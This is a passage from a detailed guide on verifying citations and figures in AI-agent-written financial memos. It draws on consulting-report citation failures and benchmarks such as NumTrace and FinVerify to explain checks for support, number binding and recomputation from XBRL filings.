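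PwC Middle East's reports failed mainly at this step. GPTZero was prepared to call only four citations fake across four reports. But one report claimed that four governments were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse, and cited a press release and three government websites that did not mention the framework. GPTZero also picked out nine claims in the other three reports that the cited sources did not support. In one, PwC wrote that China had 13 million public charging points, but the source put the number at 3.58 million. Someone had apparently used a figure for electric cars sold, a type of error that needs its own check. PwC told the Financial Times that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

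A source that partly supports a claim is harder to judge than one that doesn't support it at all. KPMG claimed that the Austrian electricity company Verbund uses AI agents to analyse data in real time. The best match for its citation is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up that is developing AI software for managing energy. A hurried reader might accept the claim because the release mentions Verbund, AI and energy, but the release doesn't mention AI agents, and the software belongs to the start-up.

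A checker should split a compound sentence into separate claims before judging its citation. "Tarn renewed its service contracts in Europe and Asia" contains two claims, and a press release about Europe supports only one of them. A single label for the whole sentence doesn't show which claim lacks support, and averaging the labels loses more information. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. A report in which every citation gives partial support averages 0, and so does one in which half the citations give full support and half give none. The paper's other measure, the share of citations with full support, is 0% for the first report and 50% for the second.

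Reviewers also mislabel citations when they confuse whether a source supports a claim with whether the source is authoritative. GPTZero marked one KPMG citation as "partial support" because the source was of poor quality. That is a fair complaint, but a weak source can still fully support a claim.

### Authority, date and independence

Whether a source is authoritative depends on the claim. Tarn's 10-K is the right source for its revenue but a poor one for whether customers like its pumps. PwC Middle East described a JPMorgan project that automated the review of loan agreements as a success for AI agents. It cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers, although the project had been in the news since 2017.

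A common form of this fault is to cite a secondary source for a primary fact. PwC took a figure from its own survey of chief executives and cited a media article that doesn't mention the survey. Even when an article contains the fact, it may report it incorrectly. Raconteur, in an article about these consulting failures, reported that Deloitte Australia had paid "a partial refund of A$440,000", but that was the price of the whole contract. A memo that cited this article for the refund would pass the first five checks and still be wrong. The reviewer should trace the fact to the document where it was first published, and the memo should cite that document.

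Code can help check whether sources are current by comparing dates. KPMG cited a 2019 press release on a Japanese railway company's use of AI agents, although nobody sold such agents in 2019. A rule that flags any source older than the event it is cited for would have caught this. Comparing dates doesn't show whether an old figure is still valid, because that depends on the subject. A ten-year-old source is fine for the date Tarn was founded but useless for its current market share.

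When a memo cites several sources for a claim, they add support only if they are independent. An EY Canada report stated that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and credited the figure to a payments company on one page and a fraud-prevention company on another. Both companies had published it, but GPTZero traced it to what seems to be a single survey from 2017. Coverage of the EY report has the same weakness. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* and an article in Raconteur both say that 16 of the report's 27 citations were to works that don't exist. Both took the number from GPTZero, Going Concern from a news release and Raconteur from the investigation itself, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. EY has withdrawn the report and, according to The Indian Express, said it was not connected to any client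 work.

Several sources cited for a statistic may all have taken it from one survey, in which case the memo has only one source for the claim. No registry records where a statistic started, but a reviewer can look for an unusual number or phrase that recurs across the sources, check which source appeared first and see whether the later ones cite it.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well a document is cited. Recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to. Both terms come from the study of search engines. Gao and colleagues (2023), who built the ALCE question set, applied them to text written by language models.

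A paragraph of the Tarn Pumps memo with five claims and six citations might look like this:

| Claim | Citations | Claim supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose from $380.0 million to $412.0 million | The 10-K; a newsletter that gives no revenue | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Equipment brought in $262.0 million | The 10-K | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Tarn renewed its service contracts in Europe and Asia | A press release about Europe | No | 0 of 1 |
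| Tarn opened a second factory in March 2025 | A press release; a trade article | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Tarn's pumps fail less often than any competitor's | None | No | None |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Deleting the newsletter would raise precision to 4/5, or 80%, and leave recall unchanged. Giving half credit for the European press release would raise recall to 70% and precision to 75%, so anyone comparing two systems needs to know how the scorer treats partial support. Neither percentage measures whether the sources are independent, so if the trade article merely reworded the press release, both would still count as useful.

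Scorers also have to decide how to score a claim that needs two sources together. Suppose the memo cited one filing for the 380.0 and another for the 412.0. Only the two filings together show the rise. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* scores a claim separately against each of its sources, so this sentence would get partial support at best, even though it is well cited. For such claims, the reviewer should read all the cited passages together.

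The uncited claim about pump failures lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, so a report that cites almost nothing can have perfect precision. Code can list every sentence without a citation, but a person has to decide which ones need one. A claim that relies on a source needs a citation, a calculated figure needs its inputs, and a judgement needs a reason. EY Canada's report shows why uncited sentences are worth checking. On one page, it gave an 89% rise in fraud attacks since 2019 without naming a specific source. A later page named a source but gave the same rise for a single year, from 2018 to 2019, and the source partly confirmed that version.

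Sometimes a real citation is in the wrong place. GPTZero found one KPMG footnote that seemed to be two paragraphs too late. An error like this leaves one claim with a source that doesn't support it and another with no source. A reviewer should check the nearby sentences before rejecting either claim.

### How accurate deep-research agents' citations are

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC's United States firm tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. It then scored each pair of sentence and source yes or no on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. A language model decided the last two scores.

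For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. For the three open models, the range was 24% to 51%, and they produced a cited report for fewer than half of the questions. A reader who finds a plausible page on the right subject has therefore learned little about whether the claim is true.

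These figures probably overstate the number of bad citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including the model's own comments. It also scores each source alone, so claims that need two sources can fail. A "no" covers cases where the judge was unsure as well as those where the page contradicts the sentence. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

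Onweller and colleagues also varied the search limit for two of the models from 2 to 150 tool calls. The share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links still worked and cited pages were still on topic about as often. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer research may also produce more sentences of commentary, which the program would count as failures, so some of the fall could come from the method. Either way, the result is a reason to limit the sources an agent is given and to be wary of a memo with a very long reference list.

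In other tests, more citations did not mean more accurate ones. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the question set that Rao and colleagues used to test their ten systems, Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but a smaller share of its citations was accurate than of Perplexity's. A buyer who compared agents by the number of supported citations would pick Google's and have more inaccurate citations to remove.

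### How well automated support checkers agree with readers

Results like these depend on an automated judge to decide whether a source supports a claim, and there is little evidence that such judges agree with human readers. Onweller and colleagues calibrated theirs by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. They also cite AttributionBench, a 2024 test that compares models' verdicts with human labels. A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored 80% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the supported and unsupported groups. GPT-3.5 is old, and current models probably agree with people more often.

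Half the flags from a citation checker that scores 80% can be false alarms. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 20 of which don't support their claims, and the checker is right 80% of the time on both good and bad citations. It will catch 16 of the 20 bad citations and miss four. It will also flag 16 of the 80 good ones, so 16 of its 32 flags will be wrong.

Tools that check whether a cited work exists should do better, because that question has a definite answer. GPTZero told Fortune (2026) that its tool, which searches the web and academic databases, is more than 99% accurate, and Shmatko and colleagues say that it misses fewer than 1% of invented citations. Both figures come from the company itself. On Deloitte's Australian report, the tool agreed with a human expert on 20 fakes, was unsure about seven other citations and passed four that the expert had flagged. GPTZero says those four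 were garbled versions of works that arguably exist. The company also concedes that false alarms are more common than missed errors, because the tool flags anything it can't verify online. It would therefore constantly flag citations to private deal documents.

Human judgments can be unreliable too. Onweller and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Seo and colleagues that compared automated fact-checkers on 14 sets of labelled examples and found that ambiguous labels substantially changed which checker performed best. Before judging whether a source supports a claim, annotators also have to find the relevant passage, which can be difficult. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of reports written by several cooperating agents, warns its human annotators that each agent numbers its sources separately, so source 3 in one set of notes may be a different document from source 3 in another.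 It also tells them to look for citations in earlier sentences and to search for paraphrases, because the writer may have reworded the source. Two careful annotators could easily compare the same sentence with different passages.

A checker is more useful when the reviewer requires it to quote the exact words that support each part of a claim. A text search can then confirm that those words are in the saved source. If the checker can't produce such a passage, a person reviews the claim. For claims the checker accepts, a person can compare the sentence with the quoted passage in a few seconds.

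## Matching each number to the right item in the source

A checker can find the exact number in the cited document and still accept a false claim, because the meaning of a number in a table, such as "380.0", depends on its row label, its column heading and perhaps a line about units at the top of the page. A quoted passage is better evidence because most of its meaning is clear from the words themselves.

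### Why finding the number proves little

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) reports a test of a plain digit search on FinanceBench, a 2023 set of questions about real company filings. The set came with 2,400 model answers that people had labelled as correct, wrong or a refusal. The search flagged any answer whose figure did not appear in the source. It caught 3.6% of the wrong answers when it covered the whole filing and 57.4% when it covered only the page that held the evidence. The filings had a median of 1,270 distinct numbers and the pages 69, so a wrong figure will usually match something in a whole filing by coincidence.

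More than half of the page search's flags were false alarms, largely because filings don't include the ratios and averages that analysts calculate. Tesseract Academy tried excusing any answer whose figure could be reproduced by some arithmetic on the cited numbers. This excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers, because with enough numbers to combine, some sum or ratio will match almost any figure.

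The search is even less reliable when a number appears more than once in a document. According to *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025), more than 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents are repeated. Unrelated facts can also share the same digits. For example, Tarn's 10-K might show 150.0 as Service revenue and, 60 pages later, as the size of a bank credit line.

### Value, binding and support

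Zhu and colleagues designed NumTrace to separate copying errors from errors of meaning. It gives each number in an agent's answer three verdicts.

The value check tests whether the agent's digits match the cited number at the rounding the agent used. For a calculated figure, each input must match its source and the agent's formula must reproduce the result. The check ignores factors of 1,000, so it passes "$412" when the source prints 412.0 in millions.

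The binding check tests whether the number is what the agent says it is, in all five parts of the binding. The support check tests whether the cited source is a primary filing that no later version has replaced, and whether the passage supports both the number and its binding.

All the claims below passed the value check and failed on binding.

| Part of the binding | What the agent reported | What the number was |
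|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | The Point72 investment group held 256 shares of Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022 (GPT-6 Astra) | One member firm's holding; the group held 2,854,645 |
| Concept | ExxonMobil had $4,892 million of debt due within a year (Claude Opus 5.5) | Only the long-term debt falling due; bank loans brought the total to $4,955 million |
| Period | The part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year was $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | The figure from a first-quarter report; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |
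| Unit | "$0.54 million" for an entry in JPMorgan's table of executives' deferred pay (Claude Opus 5.5) | $542, in a column printed in dollars |

The Point72 claim gets two parts wrong, because the 256 shares belong to a different entity from the one named and cover one filer instead of the group. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of error "right number, wrong account". *Fin-RATE* (2026), another benchmark on company filings, lists similar errors, including the wrong company, metric, fiscal period or unit.

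Suppose the Tarn Pumps memo says that Service was 39.5% of FY2025 revenue. A search for "39.5%" in the 10-K would find nothing, but a search for the correct percentage might find nothing either. The agent's calculation log shows 150.0 / 380.0. Both inputs are in the filing, but 380.0, though in the right row, is one column away from the number the agent needed.

| | Service revenue | Total revenue |
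|---|---|---|
| Number the agent used | 150.0 | 380.0 |
| Period the claim needs | FY2025 | FY2025 |
| Period in the 10-K | FY2025 | FY2024 |
| Value | Pass | Pass |
| Binding | Pass | Fail, on period |
| Support | Pass | Fail |

The claim as a whole passes the value check, because the agent copied both inputs correctly and 150.0 / 380.0 equals 39.5%. It fails the binding check, because the 380.0 total is from the previous year. It also fails the support check, because the cited row does not give 380.0 as revenue for FY2025, even though the 10-K is an authoritative source. The reviewer should reject the claim and replace it with 150.0 / 412.0, or 36.4%.

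With separate verdicts, the reviewer knows what to fix. After a value failure, someone has to recopy the number or redo the arithmetic. After a binding failure, the agent needs to use a different cell, and redoing the arithmetic won't help. If only support fails, the number may be right, but the memo needs a better source for it.

Separate verdicts can also catch an error that an answer key would miss. One agent correctly copied a 50% limit on deferred pay from Apple's fiscal 2024 proxy statement (the annual filing that discloses executives' pay), but the question was about fiscal 2022. The limit happened to be the same in both years. Zhu and colleagues could compare 374 misbound claims with a numerical reference answer, and 37 of them matched it.

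### What NumTrace tested

Of the benchmark's 540 questions, 120 are about the financial statements of 30 large American companies, 200 are about the deferred pay those companies owe their executives, and 220 are about Form 13F, the quarterly report in which investment managers list their holdings. The selection rule favoured managers whose filings contain known traps, such as amendments and changes of unit, so error rates on the 13F questions are probably higher than on typical holdings reports.

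Each of the three models answered every question once, in the same four stages from retrieval to a short report. Each model could write up to six search queries, and a keyword search returned five passages per query. For the calculations, the model chose a scale for each number and a formula for each answer. It had no web access or other tools.

A pattern-matching program then extracted the numbers from each report. It matched each number to the part of the question it answered, using first the citation and then the concept and period named in the text. Another program compared the number with reference answers that the agent never saw. A claim went unscored if it matched no reference answer and its cited source held no number whose meaning the researchers had recorded. Of 5,687 claims, 4,369 received scores.

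| Documents | Agent | Value passed | Binding passed | Support passed | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| | GPT | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| | DeepSeek | 91.6% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 5.4% |
| Deferred pay | Claude | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 1.0% |
| | GPT | 99.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| | DeepSeek | 98.4% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 6.2% |
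| Form 13F holdings | Claude | 97.9% | 81.8% | 79.4% | 18.2% |
| | GPT | 97.7% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 17.3% |
| | DeepSeek | 92.9% | 65.4% | 57.3% | 34.3% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number. Among claims that failed at least one verdict, 82% of Claude's, 77% of GPT's and 67.5% of DeepSeek's had the right number but the wrong meaning. These shares depend partly on NumTrace's definition of a binding error, which includes correct calculations with unexpected results. Excluding claims whose only binding error was of that kind lowers the shares to 72%, 62% and 54%.

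The hardest questions were about group holdings, the combined position of a manager and the affiliated firms that report part of its holdings. About 91% of the claims passed the value check, but only 41.9% to 48.5% passed the binding check, depending on the agent. For questions about a single filer's position on the same form, at least 87.8% of claims passed the binding check. Half of the misbound group claims gave one firm's holding as the group total. For example, Claude reported Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the total for the Prudential group, which held 28,526,203.

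The likely reason is that there is no warning next to the number. Each row has a column naming the other managers who share the position, and the form's instructions determine whose rows count towards the total. A diligence report can contain the same kind of error, such as a subsidiary's debt presented as the whole company's.

### How reliable the rates are

The program that scored the claims was a large source of error. In an early sample of 224 failures by Claude, 172 were scoring errors. For instance, the program misread periods written in free text and counted refusals as missing answers. After Zhu and colleagues found and fixed 18 kinds of fault, Claude's binding pass rate rose from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. They used only Claude's outputs to find the faults, so the final scorer may suit Claude better than the other two agents.

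They then froze the scorer and had a financial analyst check 360 claims against the filings. With the sample weighted to represent all scored claims, about 20% of the claims the scorer had failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it had passed were wrong. Far more claims passed than failed, so the missed errors outnumbered the false alarms, and the binding pass rate was 88.0% by the analyst's judgement, compared with 90.6% by the scorer's. The analyst could see labels from two language models while judging, which may have influenced some decisions.

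On group holdings, the review suggests that the agents did even worse than reported. The analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled group claims that had passed on binding and overturned only 1 of the 59 that had failed. But all the group questions come from nine usable groups. When Zhu and colleagues allowed for that, Claude's plausible binding pass rate ranged from 29% to 68%, and the ranges for the other two agents also extended above 50%, so with different managers the agents might have got most of these questions right.

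The results don't support a ranking of the models either. Claude and GPT declined to answer about 17% of what the questions asked for, while DeepSeek declined 3%. A model that skips hard items will have a better pass rate on the rest. Retrieval also limited all three. In a separate test with standard queries, the search returned every passage needed for only 57% of the questions.

*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) found the same kind of mistake with a different method, giving agents 500 questions that each asked for one number from a financial database. The best agent answered 90.8% correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period and 9 the wrong data series, such as gross production instead of net. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which owns the database, and they blame most of the period errors on the database's undocumented labels. In NumTrace, by contrast, 64% of the misbound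 claims had the wrong concept and 13% the wrong period. The mix of errors seems to depend on the source, so a reviewer should check the concept as well as the period.

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) graded ten agents on each step of 928 financial research questions. The agents differed a good deal in how often they found all the right inputs and definitions, but when they did find them, their calculation scores were much closer together. This also suggests that much of the risk comes before the arithmetic.

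### A procedure for tracing a number

Software can do part of the tracing, but it is weakest on numbers. *FinGround* (2026) describes a detector of false financial claims that scored 95.6% on claims about a company's attributes and 88.1% on numerical claims, on a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. A reviewer who traces numbers by hand or checks a program's verdicts can work through six steps.

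1. List the numbers. Code can extract every figure from the text, tables and chart labels. A person should add quantities in words, such as "doubled" or "a third", because a pattern search for digits will miss them. A sentence with two figures needs two entries.
2. Write out the binding of each number from the memo alone, before opening the source: entity, concept, period, unit and scope. A reviewer who sees the filing first may read the memo's sentence to fit it. For a calculated figure, write a binding for each input.
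3. Open the saved source at the recorded location. If the citation names only the document, go to the table where the item belongs, not to the first search result for the digits.
4. Compare the row label, the column heading, any footnote, the unit line and the period, one at a time. The row should settle the concept, and a footnote may narrow the scope, for example by excluding a business that the company has sold.
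5. Recalculate any derived figure from the inputs just checked.
6. Record the value, binding and support verdicts separately, the part of the binding that failed, and the correct figure. Accept the claim only if all three pass; otherwise reject it or abstain.

Periods need particular care because a column headed "2025" may cover three months or twelve. Companies also name fiscal years differently. Daloopa labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as fiscal 2022, but the agents in Kim and Huang's tests looked for it under 2023. Writing the start and end dates in the binding avoids this confusion. For a management forecast, the binding needs both the period covered and the date of issue. One test question asked for the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021, which was $56.5 million. A common mistake was to report the $60 million from a later announcement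 about the same quarter.

Unit lines can be wrong. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) confirms that managers' reports switched from thousands of dollars to dollars in 2023. Yet for 13 of the quarterly reports in NumTrace, the unit required by the rules didn't match the unit implied by share prices. A reviewer can quickly find these cases by dividing a holding's value by its number of shares and comparing the result with the share price.

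### Rounding and signs

A rounded figure in a memo can still be correct, so the reviewer needs a tolerance. Zhu and colleagues allow half a unit in the last digit that the agent stated. *VeriFin* (2026), which describes an automated verifier, allows half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports. The two rules can lead to opposite results. If the memo gives Tarn's FY2025 revenue as "$0.4 billion", the first rule accepts any source figure between $350 million and $450 million, so $412.0 million passes. The second rule rejects the claim because $400 million is not within $0.05 million of $412.0 million.

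The first rule suits prose, where writers round freely, and the second suits historical figures in a workbook, which should match the filing exactly. But the first rule would also accept 380.0 million as "$0.4 billion", and with rounding that heavy, a figure from the wrong year can pass. The reviewer should check that each number comes from the right item and year in the source, even when the digits match.

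Some differences are too small to judge. *FinVerBench* (2026) gives the example of a 0.5% error in a $100 million item, which is $0.5 million. If the filing rounds to the nearest million, a checker can't tell from the printed figures whether such a number is wrong, so it should abstain. But rounding can't explain the 39.5% in the Tarn memo, because Service's share would still be 36.4% even if both correct inputs were off by the most that rounding allows.

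Filings often print losses and payments as negative numbers, while memos describe them in words. The answer key in Kim and Huang's study gives one loss at the gun maker Smith & Wesson as −$53 thousand, so a program that compares signs literally will wrongly flag a memo that correctly reports "a loss of $53 thousand". Ignoring signs, however, can let claims with the wrong direction through. In NumTrace, 20 of 350 claims about increases or decreases passed the value check although the direction was wrong. All 20 failed the binding check, but Zhu and colleagues warn that such a claim could pass both. The simplest precaution is to write the direction as a word in the binding ("cash paid", "decrease") and compare it with the row label as well as the sign.

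### Restated figures and false "not disclosed" claims

Companies sometimes revise figures they have published, so two official filings can give different numbers for the same item and year. Suppose Tarn's FY2024 10-K had reported revenue of 384.0, and the FY2025 10-K restated it as 380.0. An agent that took each year's figure from that year's own filing would calculate growth of 7.3% instead of 8.4%, even though every digit and label matched the filings.

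For a growth rate, the reviewer should normally take both years from the latest filing, which presents them on the same basis. A memo about what investors knew in 2024 would need the figure as first reported. The record should state whether each number is original or restated. NumTrace offers little evidence on how agents handle this, because its questions about earnings per share exclude every quarter with a restated figure.

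A memo can also contain claims that a number doesn't exist, such as "Tarn does not disclose Service revenue." A list of the memo's numbers will not include these claims, so the reviewer has to add them by hand. They are suspect because an agent may write "not disclosed" after an unsuccessful search. When Kim and Huang restricted Claude Opus 4.5 to web search, it gave up on 55% of questions, in some cases after the correct answer had appeared in its search results. They attribute part of the problem to a search tool that returned only short extracts.

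Zhu and colleagues label a missing number "not reported" when the filing shows that there is nothing to report, as when a company leaves an empty column out of its table of deferred pay, which SEC rules allow. They use "not found by rule" when their program found no number but nothing in the filing confirmed that there was none to report. A missing machine-readable tag counts as "not found by rule", since the company may have disclosed the number in ordinary text.

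A reviewer can accept "not disclosed" in the first case, should abstain in the second, and should reject the claim if the number turns up. The agent should list the documents and terms it searched so the reviewer can see what it left out. For Service revenue, the reviewer would open the 10-K note that breaks revenue down by segment and also look for other names, such as "aftermarket" or "maintenance".

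## Recomputing figures from filed data and accounting rules

Tracing numbers by hand is slow, but companies that report to the SEC also publish their financial statements in machine-readable form. A program can therefore look up the inputs, apply a formula the agent had no part in choosing, and compare the result with the agent's figure.

### Tagged filings and the rules that test them

The format is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). A company tags each number in its financial statements with an accounting concept, a period, a unit and, where needed, a segment or other breakdown. Tarn's 412.0 would be tagged with the concept for revenue, the first and last days of FY2025, and US dollars. The 150.0 from Service could have the same tags plus one for the segment. A program that searches the tags for FY2025 revenue won't return the 380.0 in the next column if the company tagged both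 numbers correctly.

Filings also contain calculation relationships, which list the items that make up each total. A total equals w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is an item and its weight w is +1 or −1. For Tarn's operating income, revenue would have a weight of +1 and operating costs a weight of −1, so 412.0 − 362.6 = 49.4. According to XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 2.0* (2019), software that conforms to the standard must signal an inconsistency when the reported numbers break such a relationship. SEC rules require companies to file these relationships for their main statements. A 2014 blog post, *Primary Financial Statement Roll Up Computation Update, Insights Observed*, found them in 90.1% of filings.

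The Data Quality Committee (DQC) of XBRL US, the American organisation for the XBRL standard, writes free automated rules for testing filings. Rule 0126, described in XBRL US's *FS Calculation Check with Non Dimensional Data* (2022), checks the numbers on the three main statements against the company's own calculation relationships. If a company reports assets of 100 but components of 60 and 45, the rule computes 105 and flags the difference. Other rules flag negative values where the concept doesn't allow them, or segment figures that don't add up to the company's total.

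Most of the work in writing a rule goes into its exceptions, which make up about 70% of a typical rule, according to a 2024 XBRL US presentation. Even "assets equal liabilities plus equity" needs an exception for "temporary equity", such as outside investors' stakes that the company may have to buy back. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline*, which documents a tool for checking agents' answers, describes a false failure of 0.2% on balance sheets like Tesla's when the formula leaves out temporary equity. The rules also change, and XBRL US gives companies 60 to 90 days after approval before a new one takes effect. An older filing can break a newer rule without being defective, so a checker should record which version of the rules it ran.

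The calculation relationships in a company's filing are useful because the agent has no influence on them. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model gave Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025 as $8,946 million. That is exactly the sum of cash, short-term investments, receivables and prepaid expenses in the filing, so redoing the sum would confirm the wrong answer. The company's own calculation relationship also includes inventory of $4,804 million, which brings the total to $13,750 million.

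Figures recomputed from filed data are independent of the agent, but they still depend on the company's filings, which can also contain errors. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 violations of DQC rules from 548 filings by 319 companies. Comparing companies is harder still, because they have created thousands of their own tags and, as XBRL International points out, may tag similar items differently.

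### Why re-running a calculation finds so little

Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers by cause, drawn from a public dataset of 357 multi-step answers by five models. Two of the 190 began with an error of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. In one of these, an agent correctly computed that Citibank's pension expense would change by −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported a $6 million increase.

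In nearly all the other cases, re-running the agent's calculation would have reproduced the wrong answer. One agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Another divided the revenue of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. Dividing by the revenue of all reportable segments, which the agent had also retrieved, gives the expected 17.5%.

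Each label covers only the earliest error in an answer, so an answer labeled as a source error may also contain arithmetic errors. The labels have not been validated, but source errors would still be the largest group even if 50 of the 145 belonged in other categories.

FinVerify, the verifier that Guan and colleagues built from this study, has one set of checks, or protocol, for each category of error.

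| Protocol | When it applies | What it checks against | Errors in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | To every numerical claim | Cited passages and filed facts | 145 (76.3%) |
| Financial-model fidelity | When the question or a registry defines the metric | That definition | 32 (16.8%) |
| Comparability | When inputs must match in period, unit or scope, or the question names a unit | The recorded period, unit and scope | 8 (4.2%) |
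| Temporal integrity | When there is an as-of date | Publication dates | 3 (1.6%) |
| Accounting integrity | When the agent calculated something or the company filed a relationship for the item | The re-run calculation and filed relationships | 2 (1.1%) |

### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

FinVerify works from a frozen set of evidence and the agent's claim, which includes the reported value, the calculation behind it and any citations. A language model turns these into a structured record that gives each input's period, unit, scale and company, and a verbatim quote from the evidence. For the growth rate in the Tarn deck, the quote would be the revenue row of the 10-K, which contains both 412.0 and 380.0.

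Code then searches the evidence for every quote and discards any that is missing or doesn't contain the number. FinVerify can't accept a claim whose inputs lack the required support, so the model can't get a claim accepted by inventing a quote. It can still mislabel the number in a real quote, for example by recording 380.0 as FY2025 revenue. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often such mislabelling caused errors in the later checks.

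Fixed rules, rather than the model, then determine which protocols apply. The growth rate is a number, so source fidelity applies. It is also calculated, so accounting integrity applies. Comparability applies because the calculation's two inputs must be in the same unit and cover the same scope. Of the other two protocols, one applies if the task has an as-of date, and the other applies if the registry or the question defines growth.

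Each protocol passes, fails or abstains. FinVerify rejects the claim for a single proven violation, even if every other protocol passes. It abstains when a failure comes only from a heuristic, such as a trained model's prediction that a passage doesn't support a sentence.

When a tool abstains from checking a claim, the reviewer's next step depends on why. Agentic FinSearch separates claims that its tool skipped because a filing or tag was missing from claims that do not apply to the company. When a filing or tag is missing, the reviewer needs to find a document. Many banks, for instance, don't report current assets as a separate total, so they have no current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities), and a memo about such a bank should drop the ratio.

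### The growth rate as a set of constraints

When a formula is available from an independent source, FinVerify writes the check as a set of conditions that must all be true:

Φ = (x₁ = b₁) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ = bₙ) ∧ (v̂ = f(x)) ∧ (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each x is an input and each b is the value found for it. The formula is f, the expected answer is v̂, the reported answer is v, and τ is the tolerance. Z3, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then tests Φ. If the conditions in Φ can't all hold, Z3 lists conditions that conflict.

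Suppose the Tarn deck reports revenue growth of 9.4%, so the reported value v is 9.4. Revenue was 412.0 in FY2025 and 380.0 in FY2024, and the formula is (new − old) / old, so the recomputed value v̂ is 32.0 / 380.0 = 0.0842, or 8.4%. FinVerify compares v̂ with v as written, divided by 100 and multiplied by 100, so that percentages can match ratios. The closest of these is 0.094, which differs from v̂ by 0.0098. The tolerance is 0.0001 times the largest of |v̂|, |v| and 1, which here is 0.00094. The difference exceeds the tolerance, so FinVerify rejects the claim.

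The rejection depends on knowing which year each input belongs to. If FinVerify had identified the inputs only by their order in the calculation, the same conflict would not be enough for a rejection.

FinVerify requires more than a passed formula check to accept a figure. For a growth rate, the formula check uses the inputs from the agent's calculation, and the source fidelity check compares those inputs with the evidence. An agent that misread FY2024 revenue as 376.6 would calculate growth of exactly 9.4%, and the formula check would pass it.

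Under the published tolerance, a growth rate of "8.5%" would pass even though the correct figure rounds to 8.4%. "0.084" would fail, because writing the answer as a ratio makes the tolerance much smaller. The half-unit tolerance in *VeriFin*, which also uses Z3, would accept 8.4% and reject 8.5%.

When every input is fixed, ordinary arithmetic would give the same result as Z3. Z3's main advantage is that it lists the conflicting conditions. Guan and colleagues report using direct recomputation for one of their test sets, but their Texas Instruments example comes from that set and uses Z3.

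### FinVerify's results

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an AI judge, a language model asked to accept or reject each answer. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Decision accuracy is the share of accept and reject verdicts that are correct, excluding abstentions. From the third column on, each cell gives FinVerify's result first and the judge's second.

| Test set | Answers (wrong) | Precision | Decision accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Abstentions |
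|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 (190) | 76.7% / 56.4% | 70.3% / 62.9% | 21 / 120 | 65 / 12 | 67 / 1 |
| XBRLFiling | 600 (99) | 99.8% / 98.4% | 97.0% / 58.0% | 1 / 4 | 17 / 247 | 4 / 3 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 (22) | 87.9% / 69.7% | 80.0% / 52.2% | 4 / 10 | 6 / 22 | 17 / 0 |
| FinQA | 600 (117) | 89.0% / 85.2% | 81.6% / 37.7% | 49 / 26 | 46 / 333 | 83 / 24 |
| TAT-QA | 600 (59) | 92.1% / 93.1% | 90.0% / 40.7% | 43 / 15 | 13 / 338 | 39 / 5 |

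FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where the answers are subtotals from company filings. For 591 of the 600 answers, it could recompute the figure from a relationship recorded in the filing. FinQA and TAT-QA supply only a passage and a table, and there FinVerify accepted more wrong answers than it rejected. Accepting every answer that contained a number would have given higher decision accuracy on both sets, 83.9% on FinQA and 90.9% on TAT-QA.

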